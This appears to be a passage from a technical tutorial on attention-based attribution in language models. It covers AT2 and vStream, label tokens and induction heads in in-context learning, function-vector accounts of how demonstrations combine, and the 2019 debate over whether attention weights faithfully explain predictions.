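|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Very little | None |
| Gradients | At least one backward pass | None |
| Ablations for each answer | At least 32 forward passes | None |
| AT2 | Less than half a forward pass | About 64,000 forward passes |

Including training, AT2 takes less compute than running 32 ablations per answer after about 2,000 answers. For a few dozen prompts, running the ablations directly takes less compute, unless someone has already trained the coefficients. The AT2 page on PyPI, the Python package index, links to trained coefficients for a few popular models.

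On HotpotQA, where each question depends on two passages among many distractors, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and asked the model again. Its answers improved more than when they chose the passages using scores from 32 ablations per question.

The top-$k$ drop and LDS both define importance by removal, which gives an advantage to methods that learn from removals. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) compared several methods and found that the two measures ranked them in similar orders and tended to favour methods based on leaving parts out. A third measure, which controls how much the model already knows, changed the order, particularly for two Qwen models. High scores on the two removal measures are therefore good evidence that a method predicts ablations, but weaker evidence that it captures everything we might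 mean by influence.

The coefficients also don't identify which heads cause the answer. If one head copies a label and another attends to the same label without affecting the output, their attention weights will rise and fall together, and AT2 could assign a high coefficient to either. Telling them apart would still require intervening on the heads.

### Extending the method to images

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, adapted this approach to models that reason in text about an image. Their method, vStream, divides the image into regions, such as an object or a block of text, and learns one coefficient per head from 2,000 examples with 32 random maskings each. They trained and tested it on mathematics, science, documents, code and general images. These are the average results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking:

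| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Plain averaging | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Three other models gave similar results. The LDS of 0.31 for random scores is surprisingly high for a rank correlation. One likely reason is that keeping more regions tends to raise both the probability of the output and the sum of any positive scores. If so, plain averaging did only slightly better than counting the regions that remained. An LDS needs to be compared with a random baseline for the same reason that a head ablation needs to be compared with ablating random heads.

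The coefficients transferred less well between tasks than Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found for text. When Kang and colleagues trained on one category, the LDS was 0.70 to 0.74 on that category and 0.53 to 0.65 on the others. Training on a mixture of all five categories removed the gap.

They also trained only on examples that the model had answered correctly. The predictions stayed accurate throughout correct reasoning, but became less accurate after about a fifth of the text when the reasoning was incorrect. A method trained this way may be least reliable on incorrect answers, which are the ones researchers most want to explain.

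Both findings matter for prompts with demonstrations, on which Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not evaluate AT2. Coefficients learned from questions about documents may give more weight to heads that retrieve facts than to heads that read labels. Before relying on these coefficients for the sentiment prompt, a researcher could block random sets of demonstrations in a few hundred similar prompts, including some that the model gets wrong, and compare AT2's LDS with that of random scores.

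## Finding which demonstrations, and which tokens in them, the model uses

A head putting 0.67 of its attention on the label "positive" in the sentiment prompt doesn't alone establish which demonstration the model uses, or which part of it. The head may favour the second demonstration only because it comes last, and the position of "positive" may hold information about the review before it.

### Label tokens as anchors

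Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, proposed that the label tokens in demonstrations gather information from the text before them in early layers, and that the answer position takes this information from the label tokens in later layers. They tested this in GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Their four datasets covered sentiment, question types, news topics and emotions, and each prompt had one demonstration per class.

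For every pair of positions, they multiplied the attention weight by its gradient, summed the products over a layer's heads, and took the absolute value of the sum. They then compared three averages in each layer.

| Flow of information | Pairs in the sentiment prompt |
|---|---|
| Earlier tokens to label tokens | 32 |
| Label tokens to the answer position | 2 |
| All other pairs | 527 |

In early layers, the flow into the label tokens was high and the flow from them to the answer position was low. Both usually exceeded the average flow between other pairs of tokens, and in later layers the flow from the label tokens to the answer position became the largest of the three. The average includes the link from "superb" to the answer position, which could be very strong without raising the average much, because 526 other links are also included. The comparison therefore shows that label tokens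 matter more than a typical token, but some other token could matter just as much.

To test the first stage, Wang and colleagues isolated label tokens by stopping them from attending to any earlier token, in either the first five or the last five layers. They measured how often the predicted label stayed the same and how much the five most likely next words overlapped with the original five. Isolating the labels in the first five layers changed the output considerably. Isolating them in the last five made little difference, as did isolating random non-label words. In one news example, "World" still ranked first among the candidate labels after the labels were isolated in the early layers. But the five most likely next words changed completely, from a list that included "World", "Technology" and "Politics" to one that included a line break, "The" and "Google".

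The late block shows that label tokens no longer need to gather information in the last layers. It doesn't test the second stage, because the answer position could still read from the label tokens. To test that stage, Wang and colleagues relied on a correlation between the attention each label token received from the answer position and the label the model chose. They measured it with the AUC, the probability that a label gets more attention in a prompt where the model chooses it than in one where the model doesn't. Suppose "positive" gets weights of 0.30 and 0.12 in two prompts that the model answers "positive", and 0.15 and 0.05 in two that it answers "negative". The first group has the higher weight in three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. In the deep layers of both models, the AUC approached 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for chance.

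The association is strong, but its causal direction is uncertain. Later heads may attend to a label because earlier layers have already raised its score, as the suppressing head in GPT-2 Small does. The models also did poorly on the tasks. GPT2-XL averaged 51.9% accuracy and scored 15.4% on the emotion dataset, which had four labels. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaMA-33B, which reached 83.0% on a sentiment task with the labels "A" and "B", so the pattern isn't limited to weak models or meaningful labels.

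### Redirecting attention to the right label

Wang and colleagues learned a multiplier for each head's attention to each label token, using four extra training examples per class. This raised GPT2-XL's average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6%. Using the same examples as demonstrations in the prompt instead lowered it to 46.9%.

Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, trained models without using their final outputs, by penalising attention from the answer position to wrong labels and rewarding attention to right ones. They applied this only to heads that already gave the labels a large share of their attention, which they call induction heads. On the sentiment prompt, the threshold would be about 0.36. This criterion differs from the induction score on repeated random tokens, so the two may select different heads.

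The training updated only the matrices that produce queries and keys, using 512 examples per dataset. Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on eight datasets rose from 66.6% to 80.2%. This is better evidence than a correlation would be that attention to the right label helps produce the right answer. However, the same matrices also determine what every other position attends to, so the training may have improved how the demonstrations gather information as well as how the answer position reads it.

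### What a label token carries

Wang and colleagues tested how much the information gathered at the label positions matters. They discarded most of the demonstrations and kept either the text of the labels or the vectors the model had computed at the labels' positions. In both cases they also kept the format words, such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". Without these words, the models tended to predict common words like "the".

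| Kept from the demonstrations | GPT2-XL, same label as before | GPT2-XL, accuracy | GPT-J, same label as before | GPT-J, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 51.9% | 100% | 56.8% |
| Text of labels and format words | 51.1% | 38.8% | 53.5% | 40.8% |
| Vectors of labels and format words | 79.5% | 45.0% | 89.1% | 55.6% |
| Vectors of format words and random other words | 49.0% | 40.0% | 49.0% | 31.5% |
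| The same, best of 20 random choices | 57.5% | 41.7% | 71.1% | 52.3% |

The label words are identical in the second and third rows, so the improvement must come from information that the label and format positions took in from the rest of the demonstrations. Other positions can also be useful. For GPT-J, the best random choice of non-label words came within about three points of the labels' accuracy.

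A model can therefore attend strongly to "positive" while making little use of the word itself. Activation patching can separate the word's effect from the review's. A researcher could change the second review to "I hated every scene", leave its label as "positive", and save the value at position 23. Putting that value into the original run changes the information about the review that the head receives, but not the label word or the attention pattern. If the head's contribution to the margin falls from 0.30 to 0.10, two thirds of that contribution depended on the review.

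### The token before the label

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, found an earlier step. They checked whether the vectors at each position placed the same texts close together as vectors from a separate model designed to represent whole sentences. In Llama 3 70B, the best match was at the token just before the label, which is the colon after "Sentiment" in our prompt. The match improved over roughly the first 28 of the model's 80 layers. Label tokens matched poorly, which revises the idea that the model first assembles the meaning of a demonstration there.

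According to Cho, Kato and colleagues, the model then copies the encoded text from the colon to the label token. Finally, heads at the answer position attend to label tokens whose stored text resembles the test item, and copy their labels.

To check the copying step, they trained a simple classifier to identify a review's class from the vector at the colon, then applied it to the vector at the label token. The classifier was highly accurate there in the middle layers, even when the demonstration had the wrong label. The heads that copied from the colon also attended to it about equally whether the label was right or wrong. So when a favourable review is labelled "negative", the vector at the label token holds conflicting information from the word "negative" and the favourable text before it.

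They then blocked each connection in every layer of Llama 3 8B, using prompts with four demonstrations. The model's normal accuracy was 68.55%. Removing all four demonstrations lowered it by 17.90 percentage points.

| Blocked connection | Change in accuracy (points) | Change after blocking as many unrelated connections |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to the token before its label | −30.60 | −1.61 |
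| Test item's text to the answer position | −28.38 | −0.55 |
| Token before a label to the label | −3.42 | −0.18 |
| Label tokens to the answer position | −10.22 | −0.06 |

Blocking the label tokens removed 57% of the demonstrations' benefit. The rest must have reached the answer position by other routes, and Cho, Kato and colleagues found some evidence that the answer position reads directly from the earlier colons. The first block did more harm than deleting the demonstrations, so it must have made them misleading as well as uninformative.

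Blocking the step from the colon to the label reduced performance by only 3.42 points. Lean Wang and colleagues found a large effect when they isolated label tokens, but they cut those tokens off from all earlier text, while here the label tokens could still attend to the review itself.

The final step was unreliable, as more than half of the heads that attended strongly to labels did not attend strongly to the right ones, even by a generous standard. On the sentiment prompt, a head would need only 0.15 of its attention on "positive" to qualify, so one with 0.20 there and 0.60 on "negative" would pass. Heads that don't distinguish between labels give more attention to the more common one. With three positive demonstrations and one negative, a head that attends equally to all four label tokens gives "positive" three times as much attention as "negative".

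### Recognising the options and choosing between them

Attention to label tokens may help a model in two ways. It may show that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", or it may help choose between them. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate heads for these functions, which they call task recognition and task learning. They scored each head's output $o$ at the answer position as

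$$r = \lVert P o \rVert \qquad\qquad \ell = \frac{1}{r}\,\operatorname*{mean}_{y' \ne y}\; o \cdot (u_y - u_{y'})$$

Here $u$ is a label's scoring vector, as in direct logit attribution, $y$ is the right label and $y'$ stands for each of the others. $P$ projects the output onto the space spanned by the label vectors. The recognition score $r$ is high when a head writes strongly in that space, and the learning score $\ell$ is high when what it writes there favours the right label over the rest.

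The table shows the scores of three invented heads, assuming that the two label vectors have length 1 and are at right angles.

| Push towards "positive" | Push towards "negative" | Recognition score | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.07 | 1.41 |

The second head has the best recognition score even though it can't distinguish the labels. The third barely affects the margin but has the best learning score, because the formula divides by the strength of the head's output. A high learning score alone is therefore weak evidence that a head matters.

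Yang, Cho and Inoue tested several models with eight demonstrations per prompt, and reported mainly on Llama 3 8B. The top 3% of task-recognition heads attended more to the demonstrations' labels than task-learning heads or random heads did. Task-learning heads attended mostly to the test item. Induction heads resembled task-recognition heads much more than they resembled task-learning heads: the top 10% of heads by induction score ranked, on average, around the top 20% for task recognition but only around the top 50% for task learning.

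Removing the task-recognition heads reduced the share of answers that matched any label in the prompt from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell with it. Removing the task-learning heads reduced accuracy by about 30%, but the share of matching answers by only about 10%. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, so that there was no mapping to learn, removing the task-learning heads made little difference.

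They also replaced labels such as "negative" and "positive" with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1". Removing the original task-recognition heads then had much less effect. A head that copied any label it attended to should have mattered for the new labels too, so some of these heads may promote particular label words instead.

These results support the claim that models read from label tokens, but heavy attention to both labels may mainly restrict the answer to the two options, while other heads use the test item to choose between them. A researcher who examines only the label columns of the attention patterns could miss these other heads. They also varied more between datasets than the recognition heads did, so it makes sense to select them separately for each task.

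### How demonstrations add up

The attention that a demonstration receives seems to loosely reflect its value to the model. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) reports experiments in which each demonstration in the prompt came with a score. Across five models, the rank correlation between a demonstration's score and its average attention over all heads and layers was between 0.29 and 0.43. In the best single layer of each model, it was between 0.46 and 0.71. These correlations don't measure what the attention contributed to the output.

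*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies that contribution through function vector heads in six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. The models did word-level tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving a verb's past tense, with three, five or ten demonstrations. The main results are for Gemma-2-2b.

Instead of averaging a head's output over many prompts, they added up the function vector heads' outputs on a single prompt to get its function vector $v$. They then masked attention so that the answer position could read only from the test item and demonstration $i$, which gave a separate vector $v_i$ for each demonstration. Finally, they looked for weights $w_i$ that would rebuild the full vector:

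$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,v_i$$

They used the same weights for a whole batch of prompts, with one weight for each place in the order. The rebuilt vectors matched the real ones closely, with a mean cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) of at least 0.925 and a mean $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the fit explains) of at least 0.875.

The fit could have been poor even though a head's output is always a weighted sum of values, because the softmax weights depend on everything in the prompt. Hiding a demonstration can change how the head divides its attention among the others.

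Part of the match comes from what all prompts for a task share. When Entang Wang and colleagues rebuilt each prompt's vector from the demonstrations of other prompts, the cosine was still often between 0.80 and 0.85 and $R^2$ between 0.70 and 0.80. Scrambling the directions of the vectors reduced both to about zero. The evidence that specific demonstrations matter is the gap between the cosine of 0.925 and about 0.85, so it is much weaker than 0.925 alone makes it seem.

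Adding a rebuilt vector to prompts without demonstrations restored most of the accuracy that the real function vector restored. In a smaller check with 20 demonstrations, two tasks and two models, the cosine ranged from 0.846 to 0.965 and $R^2$ from 0.694 to 0.899. The additive account still held, but less closely in some cases.

### Recency and ambiguity

If the effects of demonstrations add up, the next step is to find what determines each one's weight. Entang Wang and colleagues compared each model's normal run with a masked run to separate a demonstration's own effect from what it gains from earlier ones. In the masked run, tokens in a demonstration could attend only within that demonstration, and tokens in the test item only within the test item, except that the answer position could still attend to everything.

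On ordinary prompts in the masked run, attention depended largely on position, and later demonstrations received more, a pattern called recency bias. Cho, Kato and colleagues offer an explanation for classification prompts. They found that the model encodes texts more similarly when they are close together in the prompt, so the nearest demonstrations match the test item best.

Attention between demonstrations reduced this bias in longer prompts. The researchers tracked the centre of attention, which is the average position of the demonstrations, weighted by the attention each one receives. If attention is spread evenly over ten demonstrations, the centre is 5.5. For country capitals, it was 5.98 in the masked run and 5.44 in the normal run. The heads also spread their attention almost evenly in the normal run, so no demonstration stood out.

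The researchers then built prompts in which some demonstrations fitted more than one rule. For example, "let → let" could illustrate either the past tense or copying, while "make → made" rules out copying. They aimed for two ambiguous demonstrations for each unambiguous one, but prompts with five demonstrations had three ambiguous and two unambiguous. In the examples below, the unambiguous ones are second and fourth. The table shows the fitted weights for Gemma-2-2b, which are shares in the function vector, not attention weights.

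| Past-tense prompts | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, masked run | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary, normal run | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Ambiguous, masked run | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Ambiguous, normal run | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

In the masked run on ambiguous prompts, the last demonstration had the largest weight even though it was ambiguous. In the normal run, its weight fell to about zero, and the two unambiguous demonstrations' combined share of the total weight rose from 46% to 77%.

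Attention showed a similar shift. Three of the ten past-tense demonstrations were unambiguous, so an even spread would have given them 30% of the attention. They received 32% in the masked run and 61% in the normal run. Entang Wang and colleagues argue that unambiguous demonstrations attract attention even in isolation. That preference was clear in some settings, but in this one it was very small until the demonstrations could attend to one another.

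### Swapping the keys

To test whether the preference comes from the demonstrations themselves, Entang Wang and colleagues swapped keys in the masked run of Gemma-2-2b. They kept the query at the answer position fixed and gave ambiguous demonstrations the keys of unambiguous ones from other prompts for the same task. The replacements had the same number of tokens, so no positions shifted. The preference disappeared, and attention again depended mainly on position. Giving unambiguous demonstrations ambiguous keys had a similar effect.

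The swap shows that the keys cause the preference, but not which property of a demonstration the keys represent. In four of the five ambiguous tasks, the ambiguous demonstrations have the same word as input and output, such as "menu → menu" for translation into French, so the heads may just give less attention to demonstrations that repeat a word.

The remaining task, translation into Japanese, helps separate the two explanations because its ambiguous demonstrations didn't repeat the input. They were ambiguous because their answers were also correct in Chinese. The unambiguous demonstrations still had the largest weights in the normal run, 0.42 and 0.37. But attention was only slightly more concentrated than in the masked run, a much smaller increase than in the other tasks. Ambiguity seems to matter, although repetition may explain part of the effect attributed to it.

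The researchers also tested whether the query depends on the demonstrations or the test item. They replaced the query at the answer position with one from a run in which they had changed only one of the two. In most ambiguous tasks, a query from a run with unrelated demonstrations shifted attention towards the ambiguous examples. A query from a run with a different test item mainly reduced the total attention to demonstrations. The exception was capitalisation, where the test item had more influence on which demonstrations the heads preferred.

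This differs from the account of Cho, Kato and colleagues, in which heads select demonstrations similar to the test item. Both accounts can be right, because they describe different heads and tasks. In a sentiment task, the model has to choose between labels, so a similar review is useful. When every demonstration follows one rule, the most useful demonstration may be the one that identifies the rule, whatever the test item is.

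### Separating routing from content

Attention between demonstrations can improve a function vector by changing which demonstrations the heads attend to, through queries and keys, or what information they take from them, through values. Entang Wang and colleagues tested these effects separately by taking the queries and keys from either the masked or the normal run, and the values from either run. For each of the four combinations, they added the resulting function vector to prompts without demonstrations and recorded the best accuracy over a range of layers and strengths.

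| | Values from masked run | Values from normal run |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys from masked run | 40% | 45% |
| Queries and keys from normal run | 60% | 70% |

With these invented figures, the total gain is 30 percentage points. Using the normal queries and keys adds 20 points with the masked values and 25 with the normal ones, an average of 22.5. Using the normal values adds 5 points with the masked queries and keys and 10 with the normal ones, an average of 7.5. These averages are Shapley values, which divide the total gain between the two changes in a way that doesn't depend on which is made first.

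The researchers counted an average of at least 5 points as an effect. Across all models and settings, they obtained these results:

| Prompts | Settings | Queries and keys had an effect | Values had an effect | Neither had an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 180 | 146 | 56 | 31 |
| Ordinary | 90 | 37 | 17 | 48 |

Values alone had an effect in only three of the ambiguous settings. On ambiguous prompts, then, attention between demonstrations helps mainly by redirecting the heads towards informative examples, which can be seen in their attention patterns. On ordinary prompts, it often made little difference through either values or attention patterns. The test measures how well a function vector works on new prompts, so it doesn't directly show what determined the answer to the original prompt.

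### Testing the order and content of demonstrations

Because of recency bias, researchers should change the order of the demonstrations before they attribute a high attention weight to a demonstration's content. Rotating the order puts each demonstration in each position once. For example, if a head attends to demonstrations A, B and C, the three orders are ABC, BCA and CAB.

| Order | First | Second | Last |
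|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B, C, A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C, A, B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

In the original order, C gets the most attention. Averaged over the three orders, B gets 0.47, while A and C get 0.27 each. Whichever demonstration is last gets 0.57 on average, so C's high weight came from its position. Rotation moves most demonstrations but keeps many of the same neighbours together. With only three demonstrations, running all six orders is easy and also varies what comes before each one.

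The prompts should also contain demonstrations that differ in how much they reveal about the labelling rule. In the original sentiment prompt, the labels could follow sentiment, or they could be positive for reviews that begin with "I" and negative for all others. Under the second rule, "The acting was superb" would be negative. Adding "The music was lovely", labelled "positive", eliminates that rule, while adding "I enjoyed the music" with the same label does not. If a head responds to how informative a demonstration is, it should attend more to "The music was lovely" than to "I enjoyed the music" when each is placed in the same position.

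A demonstration whose label conflicts with its text, such as "The music was lovely" labelled "negative", helps show which of the two a head uses. A head that attends to reviews similar to the test item should still attend to this one. Its output will favour "negative" if it passes on the label word, or "positive" if it passes on the review's sentiment stored at that word's position.

Repeated labels need their own control. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) includes a pair of prompts with the same four sentences and the same number of tokens. In one, the labels "foo" and "bar" each appear twice, and in the other every demonstration has a different label. Only the last two labels differ, so comparing the attention on an earlier label shows whether that attention depends on the label appearing again.

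Finally, the researcher can repeat the measurements with attention between demonstrations blocked. If a preference for a demonstration persists under both this block and the changes of order, it comes from the demonstration itself. A preference that appears only in the normal run depends on information passed between demonstrations. If the prompt begins with a start marker, the mask should let every position attend to it, because it often serves as an attention sink.

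## Judging whether an attention pattern explains a prediction

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose a model labels a new review "positive", and an attention map shows that the answer position attended to the "positive" label of a similar review in the demonstrations. The map is a plausible explanation of the answer, but it is unfaithful if the model relied on the word "superb" in the new review and used the demonstrations only for the answer format.

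People can't judge whether an attention map is faithful by inspecting it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with the maps doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

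In 2019, three papers disagreed about whether attention weights are faithful. They studied classifiers in which a network first turns each word $i$ of a text into a vector $h_i$. In most of these models it was a recurrent network, which reads the text word by word in both directions, so each vector can hold information from the whole text. An attention layer then averages the vectors, and a final layer $f$ turns the average into an output:

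$$\hat{y} = f\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i h_i\Big)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight on word $i$. Most of these models had a single attention pattern with a single row, so there were no heads or layers to choose between.

### Whether attention agrees with other measures

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They tested this on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the weights with the gradient of the output with respect to each word, holding attention fixed, and with leave-one-out, the change in the output after deleting the word.

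They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The table gives averages, with a range where the two predicted classes differed.

| Task | Recurrent model, gradients | Recurrent model, leave-one-out | Word-by-word model, gradients |
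|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The word-by-word model processes each word separately before the attention layer, so each vector describes only its own word. Attention agreed much better with gradients in this model than in the recurrent one. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network weakened the agreement because it mixes information from many words into each vector, while the attention map assigns that vector's weight to a single word.

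Irrelevant words could also lower τ. Most words in a long review hardly matter, so their order in either ranking is close to random. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but noted that it should affect every comparison equally. Yet gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Attention might still pick out the few most important words, which τ over all the words would not show. Jain and Wallace also did not treat gradients or leave-one-out as the true measure of importance.

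### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace also argued that if the weights explain an output, changing the weights should change the output. They shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times, keeping the vectors the same, and recorded the median change in the output. Many outputs hardly changed, even when a single word had originally received a large weight.

They then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, the model attended to "waste". Weights that emphasised "was" instead gave the same output, 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

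Jain and Wallace measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that put all their weight on different words. For example, the divergence between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) is 0.37. For many texts, the search found weights close to the maximum distance from the original weights. One exception was hospital notes from patients whom the model classified as diabetic, where moving the attention did change the output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these notes strongly indicate the diagnosis.

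Attention weights can be interchangeable when a recurrent network has spread the same information over every position. Suppose every vector carries the information that a review is unfavourable, and each would change the score by −1 if it received all the attention. Any weights that add up to 1 then change the score by −1. If only "waste" carried the information, with an effect of −4, moving its weight from 0.25 to 0 would change the head's contribution from −1 to 0. The result of the shuffling test therefore depends as much on how widely the network has spread the information as on attention.

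### Removing the most attended items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set a lower standard, testing only whether the weights correctly ranked the vectors entering the attention layer, not which words those vectors described. Their classifiers, which had five or ten classes, sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings. They removed vectors by masking them in the attention layer.

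Serrano and Smith first removed either the most attended item or a random one. Removing the most attended item usually had the larger effect, and in the exceptions the two items' weights tended to be close. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the two removals often had nearly the same effect. In recurrent models that attended first to words and then to sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset. This surprised Serrano and Smith because these models usually had ten or fewer sentences to attend to in the final layer. They suggest that several sentences often each contain enough evidence for the decision, as when a question about sport mentions the sport repeatedly.

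To deal with this redundancy, they removed items one after another until the decision changed, ordering the items either by attention weight or by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In ten of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Ordering by the product of each weight and its gradient often worked slightly better still.

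In models that did not mix information between words, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results for their word-by-word model. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, which is a more moderate claim than Jain and Wallace's title, *Attention is not Explanation*.

### The case for attention as an explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the experiments with different weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can offer "an explanation" without being the only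 one. An average film review has 179 words and the model outputs one number, so it is easy to find many sets of weights that give the same result.

They first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all, by training models with equal weights on every word. On two news datasets this made almost no difference, so they dropped them from the later tests. Then they trained an adversary, a complete model that had to imitate a normal model's outputs while attending to different words. For each text, the adversary's training loss was

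$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the normal model. The first term measures how far apart their outputs are, and the second rewards the adversary for attending differently. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on the second. The table shows the results for $\lambda = 0.001$. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

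| Task | Normal model | Equal weights | Adversary | Distance between adversary's and normal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.646 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.576 |
| Sentiment of sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.623 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.615 |

For three of the tasks, a trained model could attend to very different words and do about as well. This supports Jain and Wallace more strongly than their own experiment did, because it answers the objection that no model would produce such weights. The adversary lost much accuracy only on the diabetes task. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that such models exist and that this should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. They also found that attention is considerably harder to change than it had seemed when the weights were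 edited text by text.

The final test supports the original weights. It used a simple network trained to score each word separately and combine the scores using weights taken from another model.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Type of anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
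| Normal recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The normal model's weights helped the simple network more than weights that network learned itself, so they contained information about which words mattered for the task. The adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on both sentiment tasks. But this test measures how useful the weights are to a different model. The adversary may store information about "waste" at the position of "was". Its weight on "was" would then correctly show where the adversary got its information, but would be useless to a network that receives only the word "was" at that position.

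### What the same output can prove

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, some of these arguments rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, a method that explains the two models differently must be unfaithful.

The sentiment prompt shows why the assumption is doubtful. One model might answer "positive" by matching the last review to the second, and another by recognising the word "superb", so faithful explanations of the two answers should differ. The adversaries therefore don't prove that attention misdescribes either model, but they do show that a task and its right answers don't determine where a model attends. A right answer therefore can't confirm that a sensible-looking pattern explains it.

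Jain and Wallace edited the attention weights while keeping the model and text the same. If the output stays the same after the edit, it did not depend on the original weights, even if the model used them to compute it. So it can be true that the model attended mostly to "waste" but false that it answered "negative" for that reason.

### What carries over to transformers

The difference in how these models score words seems to matter little. Jain and Wallace mainly used an older formula, but got similar results with the scaled dot product that transformers use. Transformers also mix information across words, so a deep head's weight on "positive" has the same problem as the recurrent model's weight on "was".

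The experiments with shuffled attention weights don't apply as directly to transformers. In the recurrent classifiers, everything the final layer used came through one weighted average. A transformer has many heads, and its residual stream carries information past all of them. If we shuffled one head's weights and the answer stayed the same, another head might have supplied the label. Shuffling every head at once would probably break the model, and we would learn nothing about any particular head.

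Having many heads also makes it more likely that some track importance well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues partly answered the critics with AT2, which learns a coefficient for each head and predicted the effects of removing text even where plain averages failed. Jain and Wallace's correlations, which describe a single pattern in another kind of model, are therefore a poor estimate of how well a chosen head would track importance.

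Serrano and Smith warned that checking whether the decision changes is too coarse a measure for language models, which choose from a whole vocabulary. The logit margin avoids this problem. They also noted that attention with several heads and self-attention, in which positions in a text attend to one another, might behave differently from the attention they tested, and transformers use both.

A researcher can easily adapt Wiegreffe and Pinter's baselines, for example by giving one head equal weights to check whether its pattern matters. A difference in attention between two models trained on different data means little unless it exceeds the variation between copies of one model trained from different random starting points. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight such copies of their classifier. On SST the copies attended to similar words, but for patients without diabetes their attention varied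 a good deal.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in an existing test for comparing such scores in transformers. The test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, so methods that give higher scores keep more text. On the 34-token sentiment prompt, a method with an average score of 0.8 would keep about 27 tokens, and one with an average of 0.2 would keep about 7. The first might preserve the answer better only because it kept more text. Huang and Chan corrected for this by raising each method's scores to a power that makes the expected number of kept tokens equal across methods. With this correction, no method was consistently best at identifying tokens that were enough to preserve the output of Llama and Mistral models.

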